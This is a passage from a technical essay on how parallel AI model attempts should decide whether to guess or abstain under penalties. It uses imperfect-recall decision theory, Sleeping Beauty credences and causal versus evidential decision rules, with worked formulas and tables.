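So far, every attempt has been exactly 20% confident. In practice, ten attempts at the same question may reason differently, and some will be more confident in their answers than others. An attempt can then use its confidence, instead of a coin flip, to decide whether to guess.

Let g(p) be the guess rate at confidence p, and let S be the overall probability that an attempt submits a right answer, averaged over all levels of confidence. If confidence varies independently from one attempt to the next, a batch succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − S)ⁿ. A small increase in g(p) then changes the payoff in proportion to

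q[p − (1 − p)c] + (1 − q)np(1 − S)ⁿ⁻¹.

This expression increases with p. If a guess is worthwhile at one level of confidence, it is therefore worthwhile at every higher level. The best policy is to abstain below a cut-off t and guess above it, where

t = qc / [q(1 + c) + (1 − q)n(1 − S)ⁿ⁻¹].

When every run is a lone run (q = 1), the cut-off is c/(1 + c), as in the lone-run rule, and batches lower it. Since S depends on t, the developer has to find values of S and t that are consistent with each other, which takes a few rounds of trial and error.

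Suppose confidence in the running example is spread evenly between 0 and 40%, with an average of 20%. The best cut-off is then about 22%. Around 45% of attempts guess, and 31% of those guesses are right. The policy earns 0.303 per run. A coin toss would still earn only 0.181, because it would pick the guessers regardless of their confidence.

Much smaller differences in confidence are enough to replace the coin. If confidence ranged only from 19% to 21%, the best cut-off would be 19.8%, and 61% of attempts would guess, almost the same share as with the coin. A well-placed cut-off would do as well as a coin toss even if the differences were pure noise in the model's estimates, as long as the noise was independent across attempts.

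Differences between questions don't help in this way. If a hard question makes all ten attempts equally unsure, their confidence can't separate the ones that should guess from the ones that should abstain. Each level of confidence then has its own best guess rate. With the example's other numbers unchanged, attempts should never guess at a confidence of 8.3% or less, and should always guess at about 49.5% or more. In between, they should randomize, guessing with probability 0.24 at 10% confidence and 0.71 at 40%. Some chance of being in a batch therefore makes it worth guessing some of the time at confidence far below the 50% that a lone attempt needs.

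### How the answer changes with the service

The table again uses a fixed confidence of 20% and changes one number at a time. All figures come from the formula for U(g).

| Share of lone runs (q) | Batch size (n) | Penalty (c) | Best guess rate | Payoff at the best rate | Payoff if all guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.181 | 0.146 |
| 25% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| 75% | 10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 | −0.227 |
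| 90% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.451 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.056 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.022 | −0.005 |
| 50% | 100 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.028 | −0.254 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.654 |

The best guess rate depends heavily on the share of lone runs. Attempts should always guess if that share is below about 31% and never guess if it is above about 77%. A developer who has no idea of the share therefore can't choose a sensible guess rate, even with accurate figures for everything else.

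The size of the penalty can have a similarly strong effect. It doesn't matter when every run is a batch with a perfect selector, but if half of the runs are lone runs, a penalty of 2.75 or more stops all guessing. The batches then earn nothing, although they could have earned 0.89 each if the attempts could tell they were in a batch.

In batches of three attempts or fewer, guessing helps the batch too little to outweigh the losses in lone runs, so no attempt should guess. The best guess rate then rises with batch size to a peak of 0.66 at seven attempts. It falls in larger batches because each attempt can guess less often when many others might succeed. With 100 attempts and a guess rate of 0.17, only about 17 guess, but the batch still succeeds 97% of the time. For the batches of up to four that Codex allows, attempts at this level of confidence should abstain at least half the time.

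An imperfect selector makes abstaining more attractive. If the selector accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the best guess rate in the running example falls from 0.63 to 0.26, and the payoff falls to 0.036. Once it accepts 17.5% of wrong answers, no attempt should guess. At that error rate, guessing would still produce a net gain in a batch, but the gain would be too small to offset the losses from lone runs.

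### Why this problem is easy when similar ones are hard

The payoff U(g) is a polynomial, a sum of powers of g with fixed coefficients. The highest power in the running example is g¹⁰, because a batch makes ten decisions. Every decision problem of this type has a polynomial payoff, because one finds the expected payoff by multiplying the probabilities along each path through the tree and adding up the results.

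Gimbert and colleagues show that, conversely, any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem with that polynomial as its payoff. Chance first picks one term of the polynomial. The agent then makes one decision for each variable in that term, counting repeats, so a term with x²y leads to three decisions. Only one sequence of actions has a nonzero payoff, which is proportional to the term's coefficient. A method that could solve every decision problem with imperfect recall could therefore find the maximum of any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1.

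Finding the best common policy is very hard in general. For a single agent with perfect recall, a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether the agent can reach a given payoff is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. Gimbert and colleagues show that absentmindedness puts the problem in a class that is at least as hard, and possibly harder, made up of problems that amount to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

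Tewolde and colleagues (2026) state that the decision remains NP-hard even if the answer may be off by any fixed amount less than 1/8. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, on a set of test problems, and it finished only the tiny ones.

All the attempts share one information set, but that alone does not make the best common policy easy to find. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree only three levels deep. The difficulty can come from the number of actions, since each additional action adds another probability to choose. An attempt can only guess or abstain, so the developer has only one probability to find.

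Concavity makes the search even easier. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) tested a common method that starts from a random strategy and repeatedly makes small improvements. On their random test problems, it reached the best strategy from 71% to 88% of starting points on average, depending on the size of the problem. On some problems it succeeded from only about 1% of starting points, because it got stuck at strategies that no small change could improve.

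Zheng and colleagues' method proves that the strategy it finds is the best one, but its running time grows steeply. With two information sets of three actions each, it took 0.02 seconds for polynomials of degree 4 and 28 minutes for degree 16. They also identify a class of concave problems that the method solves at its first stage. The running example belongs to this class because U″(g) is a negative number times (1 − 0.2g)⁸, which is a perfect square. The example doesn't need the method, though, since the equation for g gives the answer directly. The version with varying confidence is also concave, even though it has a separate guess rate for each level of confidence.

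A different selector could remove this advantage. Suppose it delivers an answer only if at least two attempts agree on it, and wrong answers never match. One guess is then useless without another, so the payoff curve bends upward at first. In the running example, the payoff falls as the guess rate rises from 0 to about 0.25, then climbs to 0.012 when every attempt guesses. A developer who started at a guess rate of 0.2 and made small changes, keeping only those that raised the payoff, would end up at a guess rate of 0, where the payoff is 0.

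## What an attempt should believe about its own situation

A developer can set the guess rate without considering what any attempt believes, but an attempt with no preset rate has to rely on its own beliefs about its situation. Even if it knows the mix of runs in the running example, it still needs a probability that it is alone. Two rules for assigning that probability have serious defenders, and in this example they give 1/11 and 1/2.

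### Counting attempts and counting runs

Tewolde and colleagues stated both rules in 2023 for any decision tree, using two quantities. The *reach probability* of an information set is the chance that the agent enters it at least once, and the *visit frequency* is the expected number of times the agent enters it. Every run in the example has at least one attempt, so the reach probability is 1. The visit frequency is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.

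*Generalized thirding* weights each path through the tree by how often it enters the information set:

credence in a path = visits on the path × probability of the path / visit frequency.

*Generalized double halving* counts every path that enters the set once, however many visits it contains:

credence in a path = probability of the path / reach probability.

Adding up the paths on each branch gives a credence in a batch of 10 × 0.5 / 5.5 = 10/11 under the first rule. This *per-attempt credence* matches what philosophers call the self-indication assumption. The second rule gives 0.5 / 1 = 1/2. This *per-run credence* corresponds to the self-sampling assumption if an attempt compares itself only with attempts it can't tell apart from itself.

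With a share q of lone runs and batches of n, the per-attempt credence in being alone is

q / [q + (1 − q)n],

and the per-run credence is simply q. If only one run in eleven is a batch of ten, there are ten lone attempts for every ten batch attempts. An attempt that counts attempts then gives even odds, while one that counts runs is 10/11 sure that it is alone.

Halpern (2004) proves in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that the two rules agree exactly when every run the agent considers possible contains the same number of indistinguishable moments. They therefore disagree only when batch sizes vary, and would agree about a service that always ran batches of ten.

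The per-attempt credence can also depend on the policy. It doesn't in the running example, because all ten parallel attempts start regardless of what any of them does. But suppose the service ran up to ten attempts in sequence and stopped at the first right answer. If every attempt guessed, the average sequence would have about 4.5 attempts, and an attempt's credence that it was part of a sequence would fall from 91% to 82%.

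### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gives a version of the puzzle in which researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug erases her memory of the first waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

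*Thirders* answer 1/3 and *halfers* answer 1/2. Heads corresponds to a lone run and tails to a batch of two. With those numbers, the formulas give these same answers, which is how the rules got their names.

The argument continues. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 but acknowledges that 1/3 is the dominant answer. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that some people consider the question ill-posed.

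### The case for one third

The simplest argument is that if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings will follow heads. Elga concludes that at any particular waking, Beauty should have credence 1/3 that the coin landed heads, even if the experiment happens only once.

Zhang replies that the argument confuses weight with probability. Suppose a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails on a fair coin. Over many rounds, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. That is true, but Beauty has to work out which waking this is, and players of the game have no matching question about which unit of the winnings they are.

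An example from the philosopher Berry Groisman, which Zhang interprets differently, helps separate the two questions. Someone tosses a coin and puts one green ball in a box if it lands heads, or two red balls if it lands tails. The chance of putting in a green ball on each toss is 1/2, but after many tosses, the chance of drawing a green ball from the box is 1/3. Zhang thinks Beauty's question resembles the one about putting a ball in. The question for an attempt in a busy service seems closer to the one about drawing a ball out, since the attempt is one of many, like a ball in the box.

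Elga's main argument applies to a single run of the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally likely. The researchers could toss the coin as late as Monday night, since they need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2, as for any fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. This makes "heads and Monday" as likely as "tails and Monday". All three cases are equally likely, so before she learns the day, her credence in heads should be 1/3.

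Most objections are to the Monday step. The philosopher David Lewis held that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and rises to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday. This view has strange results for a batch of ten. Suppose the service starts one attempt, tells it that it is the first, and tosses a coin a second later to decide whether to start nine more. On Lewis's view, the attempt should be 10/11 sure that the service will not start the other nine.

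Lewis's view can also cost Beauty money, as Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008. On Sunday she would pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin lands tails. After learning that it is Monday, she would pay $66 for a ticket worth $100 if it lands heads. She would then have spent $116 to collect $100, however the coin lands.

*Double halvers* avoid this by keeping the credence at 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day. Halpern shows that this can be consistent, because the probability of heads *given that it is Monday* can differ from the probability of heads *after learning that it is Monday*. In the original story, Beauty never learns the day. Halpern illustrates the difference with a man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is. He believes that if she were unfaithful he would never find out, yet if he learned of an affair, he would know that he had found out. Elga treats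 the two probabilities as equal, so his argument doesn't refute a double halver.

Thirders also argue from an outsider's point of view. In *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a prince who meets Beauty while she is awake lowers his credence in heads to 1/3. This is correct if he is equally likely to visit on either day, because after heads he would have found her asleep half the time. Similarly, an engineer who opens one attempt at random from the service's log should be 10/11 sure that it belongs to a batch. It would be odd for the attempt to disagree with the engineer when both have read the same prompt. A halfer can answer that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, while Beauty could never have observed that.

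### The case for one half

The halfer's main argument is that Beauty learns nothing from waking up, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed. Zhang puts this in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Lowering the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 would require waking up to be less likely after heads than it is overall, but it is certain either way.

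Elga accepts that Beauty learns nothing new about the world. On his account, her belief changes because her location in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. It wasn't relevant on Sunday, but it is when she wakes, because the coin can't have landed heads if it is Tuesday. This conflicts with the *Reflection Principle*, which requires anyone who is certain they will hold a particular credence tomorrow, without new information or any loss of reason, to hold it today. Elga treats the case as a counterexample to the principle.

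It is also unclear how Bayes' rule applies here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that ordinary updating works for claims whose truth stays fixed, such as the atomic number of lead, but not for claims like "it is not yet noon", which a person can rightly be certain of at 11:30 and must give up half an hour later. The entry reports a general consensus that the standard rules need some amendment for such beliefs, but not on which amendment. An attempt's position is even further from ordinary updating because it starts with the prompt and has no earlier belief to preserve.

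The other argument for halfers is that the thirder's reasoning gives implausible results when there are many wakings. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, imagines that tails leads to a million extra wakings. A thirder who wakes up must then give heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

Bostrom's next example is closer to parallel attempts. Beauty wakes only once, but after tails the researchers also create a second person whose experience on waking is exactly like hers. The thirder's reasoning gives 1/3 here too, though Bostrom notes that the philosophers Kierland and Monton would treat copies of a person differently from repeated wakings of one person. Suppose two theories of the universe are equally well supported, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. By the same reasoning, a "presumptuous philosopher" could announce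 that this theory is about a trillion times more likely, and that physicists needn't run the experiment that would decide between them.

The presumptuous philosopher objection is a serious problem for thirding as a general theory of evidence, but less so for an attempt in a busy service that is certain both lone runs and batches exist. The philosopher uses the number of observers to decide which universe is real, while the attempt is only trying to work out whether it is alone or in a batch. The objection becomes serious again if the attempt doesn't know whether its service uses batches at all, because thirding would then count the mere possibility of large batches as strong evidence that they exist.

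Bostrom rejects both standard answers and proposes a hybrid of the two.

### When several users ask the same question

The per-run figure of 1/2 depends on treating a single run as the whole tree. Suppose two users send the question about the crashing program, word for word, and a separate coin toss decides whether each run is a lone attempt or a batch. Both are lone runs with probability 1/4, both are batches with probability 1/4, and there is one of each with probability 1/2. In that last case, one of the eleven attempts is alone.

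Tewolde and colleagues extend double halving to individual points by dividing a path's credence equally among its visits. An attempt's credence that it is alone is then 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/11, or about 30%. This credence approaches 1/11 as more users send the same question. Generalized thirding gives 1/11 for any number of users.

The two rules therefore nearly agree about a question that many people ask, but disagree about one that only a single user will ever send. It is hard to see why an attempt's chance of being alone should depend on whether strangers typed the same words, which seems to favor the per-attempt credence as a belief. The per-run credence can still be useful for decisions, where a single run is the natural unit because each run has its own payoff. From here on, the per-run credence means the single-run figure of 1/2.

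### Rare but very large batches

Real services may run batches of many sizes. Let rₖ be the fraction of runs that have k attempts. The average number of attempts per run is m = r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ + …, and the per-attempt credence of being in a run of size k is

k × rₖ / m.

The per-run credence is rₖ. The per-attempt credence in being alone is r₁/m, so an attempt can calculate it from just the share of lone runs, r₁, and the average run size, m.

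The average is very sensitive to rare large batches. Suppose that one run in a hundred is a batch of a thousand:

| Attempts in the run | Per-run credence | Per-attempt credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 49% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 65% |

An attempt that weights each run by its number of attempts should think it is probably in one of the thousand-attempt batches, although only 1% of runs are such batches. Halpern gives a more extreme case using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which heads has a 99% chance and leads to one waking, while tails has a 1% chance and leads to 9,900. By Elga's method, Beauty goes from being 99% sure of heads on Sunday to being 99% sure of tails when she wakes.

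If the thousand-attempt batches made up 2% of runs instead of 1%, and the share of batches of ten fell by one percentage point, an attempt's credence that it is in a thousand-attempt batch would rise from 65% to 79%. A developer could easily get that share wrong, since rare runs leave few records. A single research team that starts batches of a million attempts could largely determine the credence of every attempt that sees the same kind of prompt.

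### Where the share of lone runs comes from

The most direct source for this probability is the service's own records, limited to questions that leave the model about this unsure. In a log with one line per attempt, 10/11 of the lines would come from batches, and that fraction is already the probability that a given attempt is in a batch. A developer who mistook it for the share of runs and multiplied the odds by the batch size of 10 again would get 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

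Even without records, the product's design limits how confident an attempt should be that it is part of a batch. Codex, for example, allows at most four attempts, so if half of the runs were lone runs, an attempt's credence that it is in a batch could be at most 4/5. If a product never starts more than one attempt, an attempt that can tell it is running in that product can conclude that it is alone.

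An attempt has access to neither source unless training or the prompt supplies it. Records also go out of date, because a model may keep running long after its training, in products that didn't exist when its developer gathered the data. The prompt is the only evidence guaranteed to come from the current run.

### How a cue changes the odds

A cue is anything in the prompt that is more common in one kind of run than in the other. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

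new odds of a batch = old odds × (chance of the cue in a batch / chance of the cue in a lone run).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of batch prompts mention an automatic test suite, compared with 10% of lone prompts. Seeing that mention multiplies the odds of being in a batch by six. An attempt that sets its starting odds by counting attempts begins at 10 to 1 and rises to 60 to 1, which makes it about 98% sure that it is in a batch. One that counts runs begins at even odds and rises to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

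A chatty message with a greeting might instead suggest a lone run. If such messages are ten times as common in lone runs, the per-attempt credence in a batch falls to 50% and the per-run credence to 9%. When every attempt in a run sees the same cue, the two rules' odds always differ by a factor of ten.

A missing cue can also be informative. If half of all batches carry a label and lone runs never do, seeing no label halves the odds that an attempt is part of a batch. Halpern makes the related point that one has to consider how one learned something as well as what one learned.

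Cues that differ between attempts in the same run are a problem for halfers. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015), researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but doesn't know which day it is. Seeing heads tells her nothing about whether the coins match, so her credence in a match should stay at 1/2.

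The *Halfer Rule*, a natural extension of the halfer's answer to other cases, rules out the possible worlds that contradict the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If Beauty sees heads, she can rule out only the world with two tails. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coins match in one of them, so the rule gives 1/3. It gives the same answer if she sees tails, whereas thirding gives 1/2 in both cases. If Beauty follows the Halfer Rule, she therefore knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will fall to 1/3, which violates the Reflection Principle that halfers often cite against thirders.

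Parallel attempts can run into the same problem. Suppose each attempt sees a random session number, and this attempt's number is even. A lone run has an even number half the time, and a batch of ten has at least one 99.9% of the time. The Halfer Rule therefore raises the credence in a batch from 50% to 67%, and an odd number would have the same effect. If the session numbers are random six-digit numbers, a batch is almost exactly ten times as likely as a lone run to include the number this attempt sees, so the credence rises to about 10/11, the thirder's answer.

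An attempt doesn't need a session number for this to happen. It samples its reasoning at random, so after a few hundred words its context probably contains text that no other attempt has. If that text counts as evidence, no path enters the same information set twice, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two rules then coincide. To keep the per-run credence at 1/2, an attempt has to base it on the prompt alone.

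One repair Conitzer considers is to treat the current waking as a random pick from all the wakings in the actual world. An even session number is then equally likely in both kinds of run, so the credence stays at 1/2. But this version can lead two people with the same information to hold different credences.

### What a credence leaves open

Suppose an attempt settles on a 10/11 probability that it is in a batch. Whether it should guess still depends on what the other attempts would do. When the attempt weighs the gain in a batch against the 1/11 chance of a loss in a lone run, guessing beats abstaining by about 0.13 if the others would all abstain, but does worse by about 0.03 if they would all guess.

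The best answer also depends on how the payoffs add up. In one of Halpern's betting games, Beauty earns $1 each time she wakes and names the coin's result correctly. Always saying "tails" earns $1 on average and always saying "heads" earns 50 cents, so even a halfer should say "tails". If the bet pays only once per experiment, both answers are equally good. A batch is like this second bet because it gets credit only once, however many of its attempts are right.

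Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, looks for the right decision without assigning a credence. That decision depends on whether the copies care about each other's results or only their own. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a bad result need not mean that the belief behind it was wrong, because some bad results come from the difficulty of coordinating with one's past and future selves. To turn a credence into a choice, an attempt also needs a decision rule that specifies what its own choice implies about the other attempts.

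## Pairing the belief with a decision rule

Philosophers have two main theories of rational choice, and they differ in what an attempt should assume about the others.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act by its effects. Parallel attempts can't affect each other, so under CDT each attempt treats the others' behavior as fixed. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates an act by what one should expect after learning that one has chosen it. Ten attempts with the same weights and prompt decide in the same way, so under EDT each attempt assumes that if it guesses, the others will too.

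*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in which the theories disagree. An agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box alone or both. A powerful predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because agents who do that can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

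Combining each theory with each credence gives an attempt four ways to decide, and only two of them lead to the best common policy in the running example.

### Two credences and two theories

Under CDT, the attempt assumes that the others guess at some rate g and calculates whether its own guess would help. If it is alone, guessing loses 0.6 on average. In a batch, its guess helps only if it is right and none of the other nine attempts submits a right answer, so the expected gain is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2g)⁹.

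With the per-attempt credence, the net gain from guessing is

(1/11)(−0.6) + (10/11)(0.2)(1 − 0.2g)⁹.

This is positive if the others rarely guess and negative if they usually do. It is zero at g = 0.63, the only guess rate that an attempt would have no reason to abandon if it expected the others to follow it. With the per-run credence, the net gain is

(1/2)(−0.6) + (1/2)(0.2)(1 − 0.2g)⁹.

Even if nobody else guesses, this comes to −0.2. The attempt always abstains, and so do all the others.

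Under EDT, the attempt evaluates each guess rate as if every attempt used it. With the per-run credence, each kind of run has weight 1/2, so the value of a guess rate equals the developer's U(g), and the best rate is again 0.63. With the per-attempt credence, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11, and the value keeps rising until g = 1, so the attempt always guesses. It expects a payoff of 0.76, but the service earns only 0.146 per run.

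| Decision theory | Credence | Guess rate | Payoff per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Per-attempt (1/11 alone) | 0.63 | 0.181 |
| EDT | Per-run (1/2 alone) | 0.63 | 0.181 |
| CDT | Per-run (1/2 alone) | 0 | 0 |
| EDT | Per-attempt (1/11 alone) | 1 | 0.146 |

### Counting the other attempts once

A small rise in the shared guess rate changes the behavior of one attempt in a lone run and of ten attempts in a batch. The effect on a batch is therefore ten times the effect of a single attempt, and the calculation must include this factor of ten exactly once.

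CDT with the per-attempt credence includes the factor of ten in the belief, because that credence makes a batch ten times as likely as a lone run. EDT with the per-run credence includes it in the choice, because the attempt supposes that all ten attempts change together. CDT with the per-run credence leaves the factor out, so the attempt gives the batch too little weight. EDT with the per-attempt credence counts it twice, once in the belief and once in the choice.

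The mistaken pairing that leaves the factor out would be right for a service with ten lone runs for every batch, and the one that includes it twice would be right for a service with ten batches for every lone run. Either mistake can do much more harm than it does in the running example. If lone runs made up 30% of the total, always guessing would earn 0.44 per run, but CDT with the per-run credence would still recommend abstaining. If lone runs made up 90%, no attempt should guess, but EDT with the per-attempt credence would recommend guessing about 68% of the time, which would lose 0.29 per run.

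*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes how an EDT agent who counts runs looks to someone who accepts CDT and the per-attempt credence. To that person, the agent gives too little credence to runs with many attempts and counts the effect of an act once for each attempt instead of once, but these two mistakes normally cancel out. The agent could accuse that person of the opposite mistakes, so the good result doesn't show which of the two pairings describes the attempt's situation correctly.

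### From one attempt's choice to the common policy

The match between CDT with the per-attempt credence and the developer's answer doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues gave a formula that holds for any decision tree:

slope of the payoff in the probability of an action = visit frequency × CDT expected utility of that action under generalized thirding.

The slope here is the rate at which the ex ante payoff changes when the agent takes the action slightly more often at every point in the information set. Raising the guess rate also lowers the rate of abstaining, so for an attempt the formula becomes

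U′(g) = visit frequency × (CDT value of guessing − CDT value of abstaining).

To see why, suppose the developer raises the guess rate by a small amount ε. The chance that this changes what a particular attempt does is ε, and the chance that it changes two particular attempts at once is about ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. The change in payoff is then a sum over all the decision points, where each term is the chance of reaching that point multiplied by the effect of changing the choice there and nowhere else. CDT measures that effect. Dividing the chances by the visit frequency makes them add up to 1 and gives the per-attempt credences.

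In the running example, the visit frequency is 5.5 and the CDT gain from guessing is [−0.6 + 2(1 − 0.2g)⁹]/11. Their product is −0.3 + (1 − 0.2g)⁹, which equals the derivative of U(g).

A policy is stable under CDT with the per-attempt credence if no attempt would prefer a different action when it expects the others to follow the policy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the stable policies are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points* of the payoff, which are those that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum. With a single guess rate, a policy passes if the payoff's slope is zero, if the guess rate is 0 and the slope is negative, or if the guess rate is 1 and the slope is positive.

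The best common policy always passes this test, since otherwise a small change would improve it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that an optimal plan is consistent in this sense. Their forgetful driver's best plan is to exit with probability 1/3. If he follows it, the per-attempt credence that he is at the first intersection is 3/5. Exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is also worth 1.6, provided he assumes he will follow the plan at any later intersection, so he has no reason to change his mind.

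EDT with the per-run credence reaches the developer's answer more directly. The per-run credence only rescales the original probabilities of the paths that reach the information set, and the attempt's choice there cannot change whether a run reaches it. Maximizing expected utility from the attempt's point of view is therefore the same as maximizing it from the developer's. So when all attempts have the same prompt, EDT with the per-run credence always selects a best common policy.

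With several prompts, it guarantees less, because the attempt finds the best response to its own prompt while holding the policy for other prompts fixed. A policy can pass that test for each prompt without being the best overall. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two information sets in which such a policy earns 1 and the best policy earns 1.25. They credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with the general result that every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT with the per-run credence, and that every policy stable in that way is also stable under CDT with the per-attempt credence. Neither statement holds in reverse.

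In the running example, the payoff curve is concave, so only one guess rate passes the first-order test, and both pairings give 0.63. But CDT needs the attempts to be able to randomize. If they had to choose a fixed action, each would do better to guess when the others abstained and abstain when the others guessed, so no common choice would be stable. EDT would pick the better of the two fixed rules, which under the per-run credence is always guessing, with a payoff of 0.146.

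### How confident an attempt needs to be

CDT with the per-attempt credence also gives an attempt a rule that it can apply from the inside. Let a be its credence that it is alone and b its credence that it is in a batch. Let S now stand for the chance that no other attempt in the batch submits a right answer, given that this attempt's own answer is right. (In the earlier calculation with varying confidence, S was the chance that an attempt submits a right answer.) With a perfect selector, the expected gain from guessing is

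a[p − (1 − p)c] + bpS.

The last term has no penalty because the selector would discard a wrong answer. Setting the gain to zero and rearranging gives the confidence at which the attempt is indifferent:

p/(1 − p) = ac/(a + bS).

If an attempt is sure it is alone, b = 0 and the formula reduces to the lone-run rule, p/(1 − p) = c. Otherwise, the attempt should apply the lone-run rule with the penalty divided by 1 + (b/a)S, which follows from dividing the top and bottom of the formula by a. Here b/a is the odds that the attempt is in a batch.

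In the running example, those odds are 10 to 1. If no other attempt ever guesses, S is 1, and the attempt needs only 8.3% confidence to guess. If they all guess, S falls to 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, and the attempt needs 30%. If they guess at a rate of 0.63, S is 0.3 and the cut-off is 20%. An attempt that is 20% confident is then indifferent between guessing and abstaining, so it can randomize without losing anything.

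Under the formula, a cue in the prompt can determine whether an attempt that is 20% confident should guess. In the earlier example, a mention of a test suite raised the odds of a batch to 60 to 1. The cut-off is then about 10% even if every other attempt guesses, so the attempt should guess whatever the others do. A chatty message lowered the odds to 1 to 1. The cut-off is then at least 33% even if no other attempt guesses, so the attempt should abstain.

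Putting the per-run credence into the formula would be a mistake. With a = b = 1/2 and a penalty of 1, the cut-off never falls below 33%, however large the batch is.

S is hard to find because the attempt can't see what the others do. It has to predict how often attempts like itself would guess, which depends on the cut-off they would all calculate. Unless training or the prompt supplies S, the attempt has to solve the developer's problem to solve its own. S also depends on how often the attempts are right about the same questions. The figures here assume that their errors are independent.

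### When nobody wants to guess first

A policy can be stable under CDT and still be very bad. Suppose again that the selector delivers an answer only if at least two attempts agree on it, and that wrong answers never coincide. Only 10% of runs are lone runs, and the rest are batches of ten. The confidence and the penalty are the same as before.

If every attempt guesses, a batch has at least two right answers 62% of the time. A lone run still loses 0.6, so the expected payoff per run is 0.9 × 0.62 − 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.50.

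Now suppose one attempt knows that all the others abstain. By the per-attempt count, it is 90/91 sure that it is in a batch, but a single right answer achieves nothing there because no other attempt will match it. Its guess can matter only in a lone run, where it loses 0.6 on average. CDT therefore recommends that it abstain too, and the service earns nothing. EDT with the per-run credence avoids this outcome because it compares everyone guessing with everyone abstaining.

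This particular trap is easy to escape. If an attempt expects the others to guess even 2% of the time, the chance of completing a matching pair outweighs the risk of being alone, and CDT recommends guessing. A developer who tried a guess rate of 5% would soon find that higher rates do better. But if an attempt were certain that the others would all abstain, its own reasoning would not lead it to guess.

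Taking away the lone runs only partly solves the problem. If only one attempt guesses, it then neither gains nor loses anything, so universal abstention still passes the first-order test, even though any positive guess rate would do better. Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a stable policy isn't even the best among nearby policies. The agent would have to deviate twice to gain anything, and CDT considers only one deviation at a time.

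Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives an example of the same failure in a game called Three Awakenings. Beauty wakes on three days, with no memory of the other wakings, and presses a left or a right button each time. She receives $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. She is convinced that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is left, pressing right today raises her reward from $200 to $300. If it is right, pressing right today raises her reward from nothing to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses right every time and receives $100, although she would have received $200 by pressing left every time.

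No coin toss is involved, and everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3, so the bad result can't come from a wrong credence. Randomizing helps. The best common policy is for Beauty to press right about 15% of the time, which earns her about $221 on average and is stable under CDT. But always pressing right is also stable, so randomizing doesn't rule out the bad result.

Conitzer also proves that CDT with the per-attempt credence always achieves the best payoff in *additive* games. In these games, what Beauty does at one waking doesn't change how many later wakings there are or what she knows at them, and its effect on the payoff doesn't depend on what she does at other wakings. CDT with the per-run credence can miss the best payoff even in additive games. A service that sent every attempt's answer to a separate user would be additive. A batch isn't additive, because a second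 right answer adds nothing to the first, so in the running example only the shape of the payoff curve keeps the attempts from choosing badly.

A stable policy is still easier to find than the best one. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for a single player, a computer can in polynomial time find a policy that is approximately stable under CDT, as long as moderate precision is enough. Training methods that follow the slope of the payoff also tend to end up at stable policies, which may not be the best ones.

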